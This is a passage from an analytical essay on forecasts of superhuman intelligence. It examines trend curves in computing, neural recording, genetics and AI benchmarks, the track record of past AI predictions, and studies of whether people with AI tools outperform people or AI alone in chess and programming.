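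Moravec replied that computing power was the "pacing factor" under current conditions. In his model, 1,000 researchers with ordinary workstations would reach human-level AI in year 20. Ten researchers with the same total budget would have enough computing power by year 14, but he doubted that so few people could do the necessary trial and error in that time. This concession makes progress depend on how many experiments people can run as well as on how fast their machines are, and the hardware curve measures only machine speed.

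Moravec did foresee how more hardware could help produce the software. In his 1998 paper, he observed that programs for reading printed text relied on hand-built rules when computers ran at 10 million instructions per second, and began learning from examples once computers passed 100 million. He expected manufacturers to copy programs trained on large computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the machines that would run them. Developers now build AI in much this way. The hardware trend was therefore a good reason to expect progress, even though it was a poor way to predict when that progress would come.

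### Curves for brain recording

The best-known growth curve in brain research tracks how many neurons scientists can record at once. Stevenson and Kording (2011), in *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis*, found that the number had doubled about every seven years for five decades. Musacchio (2026), in *Revisiting the Moore’s law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*, gives their estimate as 7.4 years, give or take 0.4, based on 56 studies. Stevenson and Kording predicted recordings of about 1,000 neurons within 15 years, and Musacchio reports that recordings of hundreds to thousands are now routine.

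Later estimates of the pace differ. *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (Urai, Doiron and colleagues, 2021) found that growth since 2011 had been faster than predicted, especially in optical imaging, which uses microscopes to watch neurons that light up when they are active. *Accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (xcorr, 2021) reports that Stevenson redid his analysis that year and got doubling times between 4.5 and 5.6 years, depending on his assumptions. The Stevenson Lab's undated page of new records, *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording*, still gives about seven years.

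A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, put the current records at several thousand neurons with electrodes and about a million with imaging, the latter in mice. Taking 5,000 for the electrodes, the wait to record every neuron in a human brain would be:

| Starting point | Doubling every 7.4 years | Every 5.6 years | Every 4.5 years |
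|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 neurons (electrodes) | 178 years | 135 years | 108 years |
| 1 million neurons (imaging) | 121 years | 92 years | 74 years |

Even the shortest wait lasts until about the end of the century, and that estimate starts from a method that can't simply be transferred to people. Imaging also tracks chemical traces of a neuron's activity, which change more slowly than its electrical signals, and researchers who image more neurons have to accept slower or noisier measurements. For mice, whose brains are roughly a thousand times smaller than human brains, Urai and colleagues speculated that whole-brain recording could take from two decades to more than a century.

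The number of recorded neurons shows how much data scientists can collect, but recording a mouse's neurons does not make the mouse more intelligent. The number may not even be a good measure of what scientists learn. Urai and colleagues describe an experiment in which only about 18 percent of neurons in a mouse's main visual area responded to the patterns on a screen. In another, a single summary of many neurons' activity predicted an animal's choices almost as well as the full data. They concluded that recording ever more neurons may add only limited insight, depending on the question.

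Stevenson and Kording measured how much recording more neurons helps predict when a neuron will fire. It does not help a model that treats each neuron separately, but Musacchio explains that if the model includes the connections between neurons, its accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of the number recorded. Each doubling of the data then adds the same amount of accuracy, so exponential growth in recording improves accuracy only at a steady rate. Vinge's half-joking law about hardware and software describes the same relationship, but Stevenson and Kording's result is based on measurements. They expected even this gain to level off once recordings covered most of the neurons that influence one another.

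Other brain curves give much earlier dates. *Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations based on technological trends* combines trends in supercomputers, brain mapping and recording. It estimates that scientists could simulate a whole mouse brain, cell by cell, around 2034, and a human brain probably later than 2044. They would not need to record every neuron if they could work out how neurons behave from a map of their connections. Zanichelli and colleagues call that an unsolved challenge, and expect single-cell recording in larger brains to remain limited for the foreseeable future. They found that the cost of mapping had fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for a worm to about $100 for a young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

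### Curves for genetics

The cost of reading DNA has at times fallen much faster than computers have improved. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, sequencing one human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022, so the cost halved every 14 months on average. But it dropped nearly a thousandfold in the four years from late 2007, as laboratories adopted new machines, and only about fifteenfold over the following decade. Anyone who had extended the 2007–2011 rate would have expected a genome to cost less than a cent by the end of 2019.

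Sequencing cost is also an input. Cheaper sequencing makes research easier, but it doesn't change anyone's DNA or reveal which variants affect intelligence. *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes* (Kording, 2011) suggests that molecular biology might advance even faster than computers, and that this could shift the bottleneck in neuroscience from obtaining data to interpreting it. The bottleneck in genetics has shifted in a similar way. Sequencing a genome costs $500, so making it free would save a couple very little compared with the price of fertility treatment.

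Polygenic scores, which add up many small genetic associations to predict a trait, are somewhat closer to a measure of ability. Researchers usually judge a score by the share of the differences between people that it accounts for. In 2013 Rietveld and colleagues used data from about 100,000 people to build a score that accounted for about 2 percent of the variation in years of schooling. Lee and colleagues reached 11 to 13 percent in 2018 with 1.1 million people, and Okbay and colleagues reached 12 to 16 percent in 2022 with three million.

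This curve cannot keep doubling, because no score can account for more than 100 percent of the differences between people, and the genetic limit is lower. Growth has slowed in the latest results, where nearly tripling the number of people studied added only a few percentage points. Years of schooling also depend on more than intelligence, including money, health and family. Above all, the curve measures how well scientists can predict existing differences. Better prediction raises ability only if parents or doctors use it to choose or change embryos, and the size of that gain depends on much more than the score.

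### Curves that measure what AI can do

Some AI researchers plot performance directly, which makes the fourth step of a trend argument much shorter. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's "time horizon" is how long people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025.

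The same publication contains three doubling times, depending on where the data begin. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. Extending each trend from that point gives very different waits for a month of full-time work (about 167 hours) and a year (about 2,000 hours):

| Data window | Doubling time | Wait for a month-long task | Wait for a year-long task |
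|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 22 months | 3.7 years |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 15 months | 2.5 years |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 10 months | 1.7 years |

The longest window has the most data, but older, slower progress strongly affects its result. The shortest follows recent progress more closely but includes fewer models, so one unusual release can shift the estimate. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute used a stricter test, requiring success on 80 percent of attempts, and estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months, which is close to the middle row.

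The measured values are uncertain too. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), METR reported a correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. By May, METR was warning in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The figure for Mythos Preview is therefore a lower bound at the edge of what the test can measure. Every wait in the table depends on extending the curve beyond the range that METR can measure reliably.

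Extrapolation is also difficult because test tasks differ from jobs. A test needs a clear goal and a way to score the answer, but much of a year's work consists of deciding what to do, dealing with other people and noticing when the original goal was wrong. A model with a one-year horizon would complete half the year-long tasks of the kind that METR can score, which would be remarkable, but it might still fail at running a laboratory for a year. The trend supports a forecast that AI will soon handle longer software tasks much more strongly than it supports a date for superhuman intelligence.

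The Epoch Capabilities Index covers a wider range of abilities. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests into one scale by estimating how hard each test is and how capable each model is. This lets researchers compare models that took different tests, and add harder tests once models have mastered the old ones. GPT-4 scored about 126 and GPT-5 scored 150. In *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), Epoch gave OpenAI's newest model 167.

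Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found, using data up to December 2025, that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. Epoch's September 2026 update, with a slightly later starting point, gives 14 points a year. Progress on this measure has therefore been fast and fairly steady for two years, with no sign of runaway acceleration or a stall in the overall trend.

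At that pace the best model would score about 181 in September 2027. But the index has no natural zero and no score at which a model becomes superhuman, so the trend argument is missing its third step. Epoch's points, like IQ points, show which of two systems did better. A forecaster who wants a date for superhuman intelligence needs a threshold from another source.

Both AI curves also measure AI working without a person. They cannot show whether a person using a better model would still add anything to its work, so even a perfect forecast of AI performance would not tell us when superhuman augmentation will arrive.

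## How have earlier forecasts of this kind fared?

People have predicted dates for superhuman intelligence since the 1960s, and some of those dates have passed. Judging these forecasts fairly requires their original wording, because later accounts often leave out conditions or qualifiers such as "probably".

Good thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine, one better than any person at every intellectual activity, would exist before the twentieth century ended. Bostrom's 1998 paper set a similar target, a mind much better than the most gifted people at almost everything, from science to social skills.

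Kurzweil's nearer forecast is easier to check. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) quotes him predicting that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In that test, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

In April 2017 Elon Musk described the plans of his new brain-implant company, Neuralink, to the blogger Tim Urban. He estimated that an interface was "about eight to 10 years away" from being usable by people with no disability, according to GeekWire. He also hoped to have a product for severe brain injuries on the market in about four years, Entrepreneur reported.

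| Forecaster | Made | What he forecast | Window closes | Result by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | End of 2000 | Missed |
| Vinge, first version | 1993 | Superhuman intelligence "during the next thirty years" | March 2023 | Missed |
| Vinge, outer limit: AI | 1993 | "Surprised" if before 2005 or after 2030 | End of 2030 | Open, and depends on the definition |
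| Vinge, outer limit: augmentation | 1993 | The same | End of 2030 | Open, but far behind AI |
| Bostrom | 1998 | A "case for believing" in superhuman AI within the first third of this century | End of 2033 | Open |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | Computer passes the Turing test | End of 2029 | Passed in a short form, open in a strict one |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Singularity in about 2045 | 2045 | Open |
| Musk, patients | 2017 | Product on the market in "about four years" | 2021 | Missed |
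| Musk, healthy users | 2017 | Usable in "eight to 10 years" | April 2027 | Not met after eight years |

All three forecasts whose windows have closed were wrong, but three is a small sample, and some were further off than others. Good's phrase covers any probability from 51 to 99 percent. If he meant 51, his forecast was almost as likely to fail as to succeed. Vinge's thirty years ran out in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. That model had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes on METR's tests and was far from superhuman. Nothing superhuman arrived before 2005, as Vinge had also predicted.

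In a 2008 postscript to *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately, because someone could also outline a case against superintelligence arriving by 2033. He put the chance that it would below 50 percent, so if it doesn't, the mistake will belong to people who quote the paper as a prediction. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, he wrote that the history of AI was "littered with broken promises", but thought human-level machines might well appear within half a century.

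The 1998 paper was also wrong about the method. Bostrom guessed that by about 2012 neuroscientists would know enough about the brain's basic principles for engineers to copy them. He doubted that backpropagation, the usual way of training neural networks, would scale beyond a few thousand neurons, but developers have since used it to train today's largest models. A forecaster who is wrong about the method can still be right about the timing.

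Kurzweil forecast that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Whether one already has depends on how strict the test is. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, gave judges five minutes with a person and a machine. The judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time when the researchers instructed it to act like one. Kurzweil's 2002 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor requires two-hour interviews, which make imitating a person much harder. Both versions test whether a machine can imitate a person, which would not establish that it is more intelligent than one.

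Musk predicted when healthy people could use a brain interface, but not how much more intelligent it would make them. According to Fortune (2017), he added that the date depended heavily on regulators and on how well the devices worked in people with disabilities. These conditions give him an excuse for missing the date, although anyone forecasting a medical device should expect regulators to take time. A reporter answered "it's not going to happen" in MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don’t Believe It*.

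The evidence so far supports the sceptics. Musk first aimed to start Neuralink's human trials in 2020, but Fortune (2022) reported that the company had delayed them several times. The trials have since begun, and Contrary Research, which publishes company profiles for investors, describes them as aimed at helping people with paralysis, with enhancement to come "eventually".

The estimate also assumed much faster progress than in the past. In Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, Urban reports that the team named a million simultaneously recorded neurons as the level that could change the world. The maximum at the time was about 500. To reach a million in ten years, the number would have to double every 11 months, whereas Stevenson and Kording had measured a doubling time of 7.4 years. A useful device might need far fewer neurons, but Urban thought the industry needed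 a breakthrough comparable to the integrated circuit.

### Do the AI systems of late 2026 count?

The latest date Vinge gave for superhuman intelligence is four years away, and whether AI has already fulfilled his forecast depends on what "superhuman" means. In 1993 he wrote only of "greater than human intelligence", but by 2010 he described creatures that "surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension". He also called the Singularity the most likely "non-catastrophic" outcome, so his forecast would not be wrong if a catastrophe prevented it.

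There is a serious case for counting current systems as superhuman. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions. No single person could match both results, and Vinge never required a superhuman machine to think like a human.

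Two 2026 reports count against the claim that AI can do every part of research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes an "automated research intern" that handles tasks of a few days under human direction, while people set the priorities.

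Vinge also expected consequences that have not followed. He called an intellectual runaway the essence of the Singularity, whereas Epoch's index shows fast but fairly steady progress. He also listed symptoms that would come first, including the automation of higher and higher-level jobs until "true" technological unemployment arrived. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement, so this is at most an early symptom.

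Vinge's distinction between weak and strong superhumanity doesn't settle the matter, because even weak superhumanity starts from a human-equivalent mind. Today's systems are not human-equivalent, since they beat experts at some tasks but fail at others that a competent colleague could do.

Vinge's AI forecast has not come true by his own 2010 definition, but it still could by the end of 2030. By a looser definition, which requires only beating the best humans in several demanding fields, it already has. The stricter definition is fairer, because a loose enough one would have been met in 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess.

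Vinge thought augmentation was very likely an easier route to superhuman intelligence than AI, but so far AI has advanced much further. No drug, implant or genetic change has produced a person who outthinks the best unaided humans, and a child born from an embryo edited today would be only about three in 2030. That leaves tools. Musk told Urban "You're already digitally superhuman", because one person with a laptop could outdo an Empire State Building full of people with calculators. But the laptop does the arithmetic, and people could have made the same claim about workstations in 1993.

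### Is AI always twenty years away?

It takes more than a handful of famous forecasts to show whether forecasters share a bias. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, working for the Singularity Institute, searched the literature since 1950 and collected 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level machines. For his analysis with Sotala, Armstrong reduced each of those 95 to a single year, such as the midpoint of a range or the year to which someone gave a 50 percent chance.

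The predicted dates varied widely, often by fifty years between experts. Even so, 21 of 62 expert predictions (34 percent) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39 percent) gave a date 16 to 25 years away. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

That conclusion came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public data had no column for expertise, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. They had apparently used a column that recorded how someone reached a prediction, in which "expert authority" meant roughly an expert's unexplained intuition. Good, Kurzweil and Moravec each appeared in both groups. Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by occupation, separating researchers who work on artificial general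 intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with the full range of human abilities, from other AI researchers:

| Group | Predicted 10–25 years ahead | Predicted more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ a great deal, although the samples are small. Armstrong still saw a preference for predictions of 10 to 25 years in every group except "others". Neither version of the analysis could measure accuracy, because human-level AI had not arrived.

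AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* cleans up the same collection. It removes duplicates, summaries of surveys and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and adds a few missing predictions, for a total of 65. The predicted wait was similar for predictions made before and after 2000, and its correlation with the year of prediction was only 0.13. If forecasters were converging on a fixed date, the wait should shrink as the years pass. The low correlation is only weak evidence that they weren't, because most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another.

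All six predictions from before 1980 had human-level AI arriving sooner than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance about once in 64 tries. But these famous early optimists were not typical of their field. Donald Michie's survey in the early 1970s reached about ten times as many people, and most of them did not expect human-level AI by 2014.

AI Impacts found a similar gap in later data. Median dates from surveys were roughly a decade later than those from public statements by comparable people, though the difference ranged from two years earlier to 23 years later. People with startling views have more reason to publish them. Among forecasts made since 2000, AGI researchers gave a median date of 2033, compared with 2051 for other AI researchers. AGI researchers may know more, or people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to work on it. Good, Vinge, Kurzweil and Musk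 all volunteered their forecasts, so a table of famous predictions probably makes the field look more reckless than it was.

A less flattering explanation is that people predict what they hope to live to see. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired, called this the Maes-Garreau law. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, the computer scientist Pattie Maes found that forecasters' predicted dates for mind uploading matched the years in which they would turn seventy, but nobody kept her data.

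The larger collection gives little support to the idea that forecasters predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these (22 percent) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the idea were right, older people would predict much shorter waits, but AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017 between age and predicted wait, which is practically zero. The pattern might still hold for predictions about uploading or the Singularity, which could save a forecaster's life more directly than human-level AI would.

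### Forecasters who expected too little

Sceptics as well as optimists have made forecasts that were badly wrong. In a talk about the 2012 study, Armstrong recalled that the researchers at the 1956 Dartmouth AI conference expected to get close to general intelligence in a few months of work. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus claimed that AI had nearly reached its limit.

More recently, the problem has been underestimation. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reported that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. Estimates can also go out of date quickly. A forecaster who expected the best score on FrontierMath to rise tenfold in fourteen months would still have been far too low.

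This finding weakens any argument that superhuman AI must be far away because experts think so. It doesn't show how much earlier the date should be, because experts can underestimate AI's test scores and still be right that the tests leave out much of what people do.

### How much to discount a new forecast

Armstrong and Sotala had a good explanation for why the dates disagreed so much, and the spreadsheet error does not affect it. People develop reliable judgement when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but someone who predicts human-level AI in twenty years makes one such forecast and may retire before learning the answer. Progress is also easier to predict when it needs only steady effort than when it needs a new idea. Many forecasters assumed that enough computing power would produce AI, but did not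 show that no new idea was necessary.

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014), a later set of case studies, concluded that experts are generally overconfident and that models do better than expert judgement. That favours an explicit trend argument over a hunch, because other people can check the argument's steps.

A poor record is a reason to ignore a forecast, not to believe the opposite. Suppose 35 percent of forecasters would say "about twenty years" whether AI were near or a century away. Hearing them say it should then not change anyone's estimate. A run of misses should not change it either. If superhuman AI arrives in 2040, everyone who predicted before 2020 that it would arrive within twenty years was too early, and until 2040 their misses would look the same as if it were impossible.

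Counting failures also favours predictions with late dates. By 2012 only 15 of the 95 dated predictions had failed, and a forecast of 2050 could not yet have failed. A prediction that AI will never arrive can't fail by missing a date, because it doesn't give one.

Forecasters who predict next year's test scores now learn within months whether they were right, so they can correct the kind of error that the Forecasting Research Institute found. Their short-range forecasts deserve more trust than anyone's date for superhuman intelligence. People who make forecasts about implants wait longer for feedback because each trial takes years, and those who make forecasts about edited genomes would wait longest.

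The missed dates are also poor evidence about whether anyone could stop the technology. Good's machine failed to appear because nobody in the twentieth century knew how to build it, not because governments banned it.

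## Do people with AI tools outperform people and AI alone?

Software tools are the easiest form of augmentation to test, because researchers can give a tool to one group, withhold it from another and compare the results within weeks. In chess, which Vinge proposed as a trial, researchers can also measure how well the machine does alone, because programs can enter tournaments by themselves.

### Human-computer chess

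Vinge described computer-assisted chess in his 1984 novel *The Peace War*. Kasparov first tried it in public in June 1998, a year after he lost to Deep Blue. In Advanced Chess, as he called it, each player consults a program during the game but chooses every move himself. Kasparov wrote in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that the aim was "the highest level of chess ever played".

At the first event, in León, Spain, Kasparov and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov each used the program Fritz 5, had an hour per game, and tied 3–3. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers, so the programs may have reduced his advantage, though ten games are too few to be sure. Fritz did not compete by itself, so the match did not test whether either man using Fritz played better than Fritz alone.

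A 2005 "freestyle" chess tournament came closer to a proper test because it was open to grandmasters with computers, amateurs with computers, and machines alone. According to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*, neither version of the powerful chess machine Hydra reached the quarter-finals. Six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players working with computers. Only one machine got that far without human help, and a grandmaster with a weaker computer outclassed it.

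The remaining team won the tournament. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) identified its members as two amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, rated 1685 and 1398, who used three computers. By the standard rating formula, an unaided player rated 1685 would score about half a point in 100 games against a grandmaster rated 2600.

HiLobrow's *Chess Match (11)* reprints Kasparov's explanation that "Weak human + machine + better process" had beaten both a strong computer alone and a strong human with a worse process. The amateurs were very good at directing their computers to examine a position deeply. Kasparov's formula rests on one winner of one tournament, though people often quote it as a general law of human-machine teams. Six of the eight quarter-finalists had titled players, so skill at chess evidently still helped a good deal.

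As engines improved, the human contribution shrank. Hydra won the second tournament in the series. By 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen and others found it hard to see any major advantage for teams over engines alone. The engine Zor won a 2017 freestyle tournament, and the best human-computer team came third. Kasparov said that year that a team with the right operator could still beat the best machine. One tournament isn't enough to prove him wrong, but any remaining advantage was much smaller than in 2005.

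In *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*, Collins quotes Kasparov's view that the period in which people and machines competed at chess is a "tiny dot" on the historical timeline. The period in which a person and a machine together clearly played better than the machine alone was not much longer. Throughout that time, engines improved people's play by a growing amount. Anyone who copies a modern engine's moves can now beat the world champion, but the engine could also do so alone.

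### What the experiments found

Chess could be a special case, since it has fixed rules and a clear winner. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) looked for the same pattern elsewhere by combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only experiments that reported how well the person, the AI and the team each performed.

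The experiments used different measures, such as accuracy and error, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each difference to a common scale called Hedges' g:

g = (team's average − comparison average) / standard deviation

They also applied a small correction for experiments with few participants. A g of 0.5 means the team scored half an SD higher on one task, such as spotting fake reviews, which is not the same as gaining 7.5 IQ points.

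Teams beat people working alone by 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average team did as well as an unaided person at the 74th percentile. But teams scored 0.23 below whichever of the two did better alone. The shortfall varied greatly with the task and with who was stronger:

| Experiments | Team compared with the better of the two alone (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
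| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Person stronger than AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI stronger than person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In a decision task, people choose from a fixed set of options, for example by judging whether a review is genuine. In a creation task, they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain on creation tasks could be due to chance, since there were only 34 results, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people and machines can divide creative work, with the person doing the parts that need insight and the machine filling in the routine parts. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the machine each made the whole decision, and the person then had the final say.

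One set of experiments in the collection shows why it matters whether people or the AI are better at a task. The same pool of participants used the same interface for different tasks, and the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time in each. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time and people with the AI 69 percent, 4 points below the AI alone. On pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time and people with the AI 90 percent, 17 points above the AI alone. The AI raised people's accuracy more on hotel reviews (14 points against 9), even though the team beat the AI only on birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

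Many designers of such systems have tried to help people with that judgement by showing how confident the AI is or explaining its answer, but neither made a significant difference in the 2024 analysis. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, too few to show whether that works better.

The comparison with "the better of the two" is slightly harsh on teams. If a person and a machine are equally good, chance will put one of them ahead in any small experiment, and the team then has to beat the luckier score. The analysis also leaves out tasks that neither person nor machine can do alone, where a team might help most. But the harsh comparison can't explain why teams gained when people were stronger and lost when machines were stronger, since it was the same in both cases.

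Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. Their collection of 1,955 results from 420 papers is much larger than the first and has almost no overlap with it. Teams beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people or AI alone by 0.35, with a confidence interval of −0.52 to −0.18. The shortfall therefore persists with generative AI, but it has not necessarily grown, because this interval overlaps with the one from 2024.

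Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the machine's score when it worked alone. The rest, more than 90 percent, could show whether AI helped people but not whether the team outperformed the AI alone. Teams did better when the person and the machine divided the work. Explanations, which had made no significant difference in 2024, were now associated with larger gains over people alone. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that these patterns are exploratory, because experiments in which people and machines divide the work may also differ in other ways.

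For *AutoAnalysis*, AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each of three stages, which they call a sanity check rather than a reliability study. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, and since peer review is slow, few of the experiments can have used the strongest models of 2026.

### Why complementarity can shrink as the machine improves

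Suppose a person and a machine each answer 1,000 questions, and when their answers differ, the person decides whose to use. If both are right, the team is right, and if both are wrong, it is wrong. Her judgement matters only when exactly one of them is right. Let a be the number of questions that only she gets right, b the number that only the machine gets right, and q the share of these cases in which she trusts the right one. The team's score is

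P = (both right) + q × (a + b)

On its own, the machine gets every question that both get right, plus b. The team therefore beats the machine only if q is greater than b / (a + b).

Now let her be right on 70 percent of questions and pick the right answer in three quarters of those disagreements, while the machine improves from 70 percent to 99. If her mistakes and the machine's are unrelated, the results are:

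| | Machine right on 700 | Machine right on 900 | Machine right on 990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 490 | 630 | 693 |
| Only the person right | 210 | 70 | 7 |
| Only the machine right | 210 | 270 | 297 |
| Team's score | 805 | 885 | 921 |
| Tool gain | +105 | +185 | +221 |
| Human's contribution | +105 | −15 | −69 |
| Judgement needed to beat the machine | 50% | 79% | 98% |

Her results improve at every step, but her contribution turns negative. Her judgment is as good as before, but a better machine leaves fewer mistakes for her to catch and more right answers for her to overrule. Even with perfect judgment, she could add only 7 points to the strongest machine, compared with 210 to the weakest.

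She could avoid this loss by following the machine every time, which would match its score, or by overruling it only when she is very sure. Overruling it helps on average if she is right more often than the machine in the cases where she does so. But with the strongest machine, such cases are rare, and she would have to stay alert through hundreds of questions to catch a handful of errors.

The result also depends on the assumption that their mistakes are unrelated. She has even less to add if they both get the same hard questions wrong. But if the machine makes blunders that are obvious to a person, she could judge with more than 98 percent accuracy and remain useful for much longer. That may have helped the chess teams of 2005, when engines still misjudged positions that a strong player could assess correctly.

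This example doesn't cover people who do a different part of the job from the machine. Someone who chooses the questions, or knows a fact the machine wasn't given, can remain valuable however good its answers are. Software development is a better place to look for such contributions, because programmers decide what to build and check the result as well as writing code.

### Programmers at work

Early trials of AI coding tools found that people using them worked faster. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports that 96 Google engineers took about 21 percent less time on a complex task when they had AI features, though the estimate was imprecise. The researchers set the task, which made the comparison easy but left out much of what makes ordinary programming hard.

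*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested AI tools on real work. The researchers, from METR, asked 16 experienced programmers to list jobs that needed doing on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They then randomly assigned each job to either allow or forbid AI. Across 246 jobs, those that allowed AI took 19 percent longer (95 percent confidence interval, 2 to 39 percent longer).

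The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20 percent. Self-reports can therefore be wrong even about whether a tool helps or hinders. The slowdown may not apply widely, because the programmers knew their code unusually well and worked on projects with strict standards and more than a million lines on average. Becker and colleagues warned that many of the causes they found were specific to that setting, and that later models might speed up the same people.

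That may have happened, but the follow-up could not measure it well. METR (2026) recruited 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, for a second experiment that began in August 2025. With AI, the returning programmers' tasks took 18 percent less time (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and the new programmers' tasks took 4 percent less (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Neither result rules out the possibility that AI had no effect.

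METR considers the data unreliable mainly because programmers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed held back jobs they did not want to risk doing without AI. AI would probably have helped most with these jobs, so the experiment likely understated the gain. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off some participants. Some of those who took part ran several agents at once and could not easily say how long each job took.

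*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of refusals by using a company's records instead of an experiment. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months. He measured output in pull requests, sets of code changes that a programmer submits for others to check and add to the product. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

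Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To separate the effect of AI from other changes at the company, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use. Much of that gain came from accumulated use rather than an immediate jump.

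The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them. Two stricter methods gave average adoption effects of only about 14 and 18 percent, and neither was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows over time. They also call the company an unusually favourable site, with no limits on AI spending, so its gain is probably closer to the maximum than to the average.

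AI helped much less in older projects. Adoption was associated with 44 percent more pull requests in projects created since 2022, but only 12 percent more in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. This fits the slowdown that Becker and colleagues measured in large, mature projects, and it suggests that the two studies' results conflict less than they first appear to.

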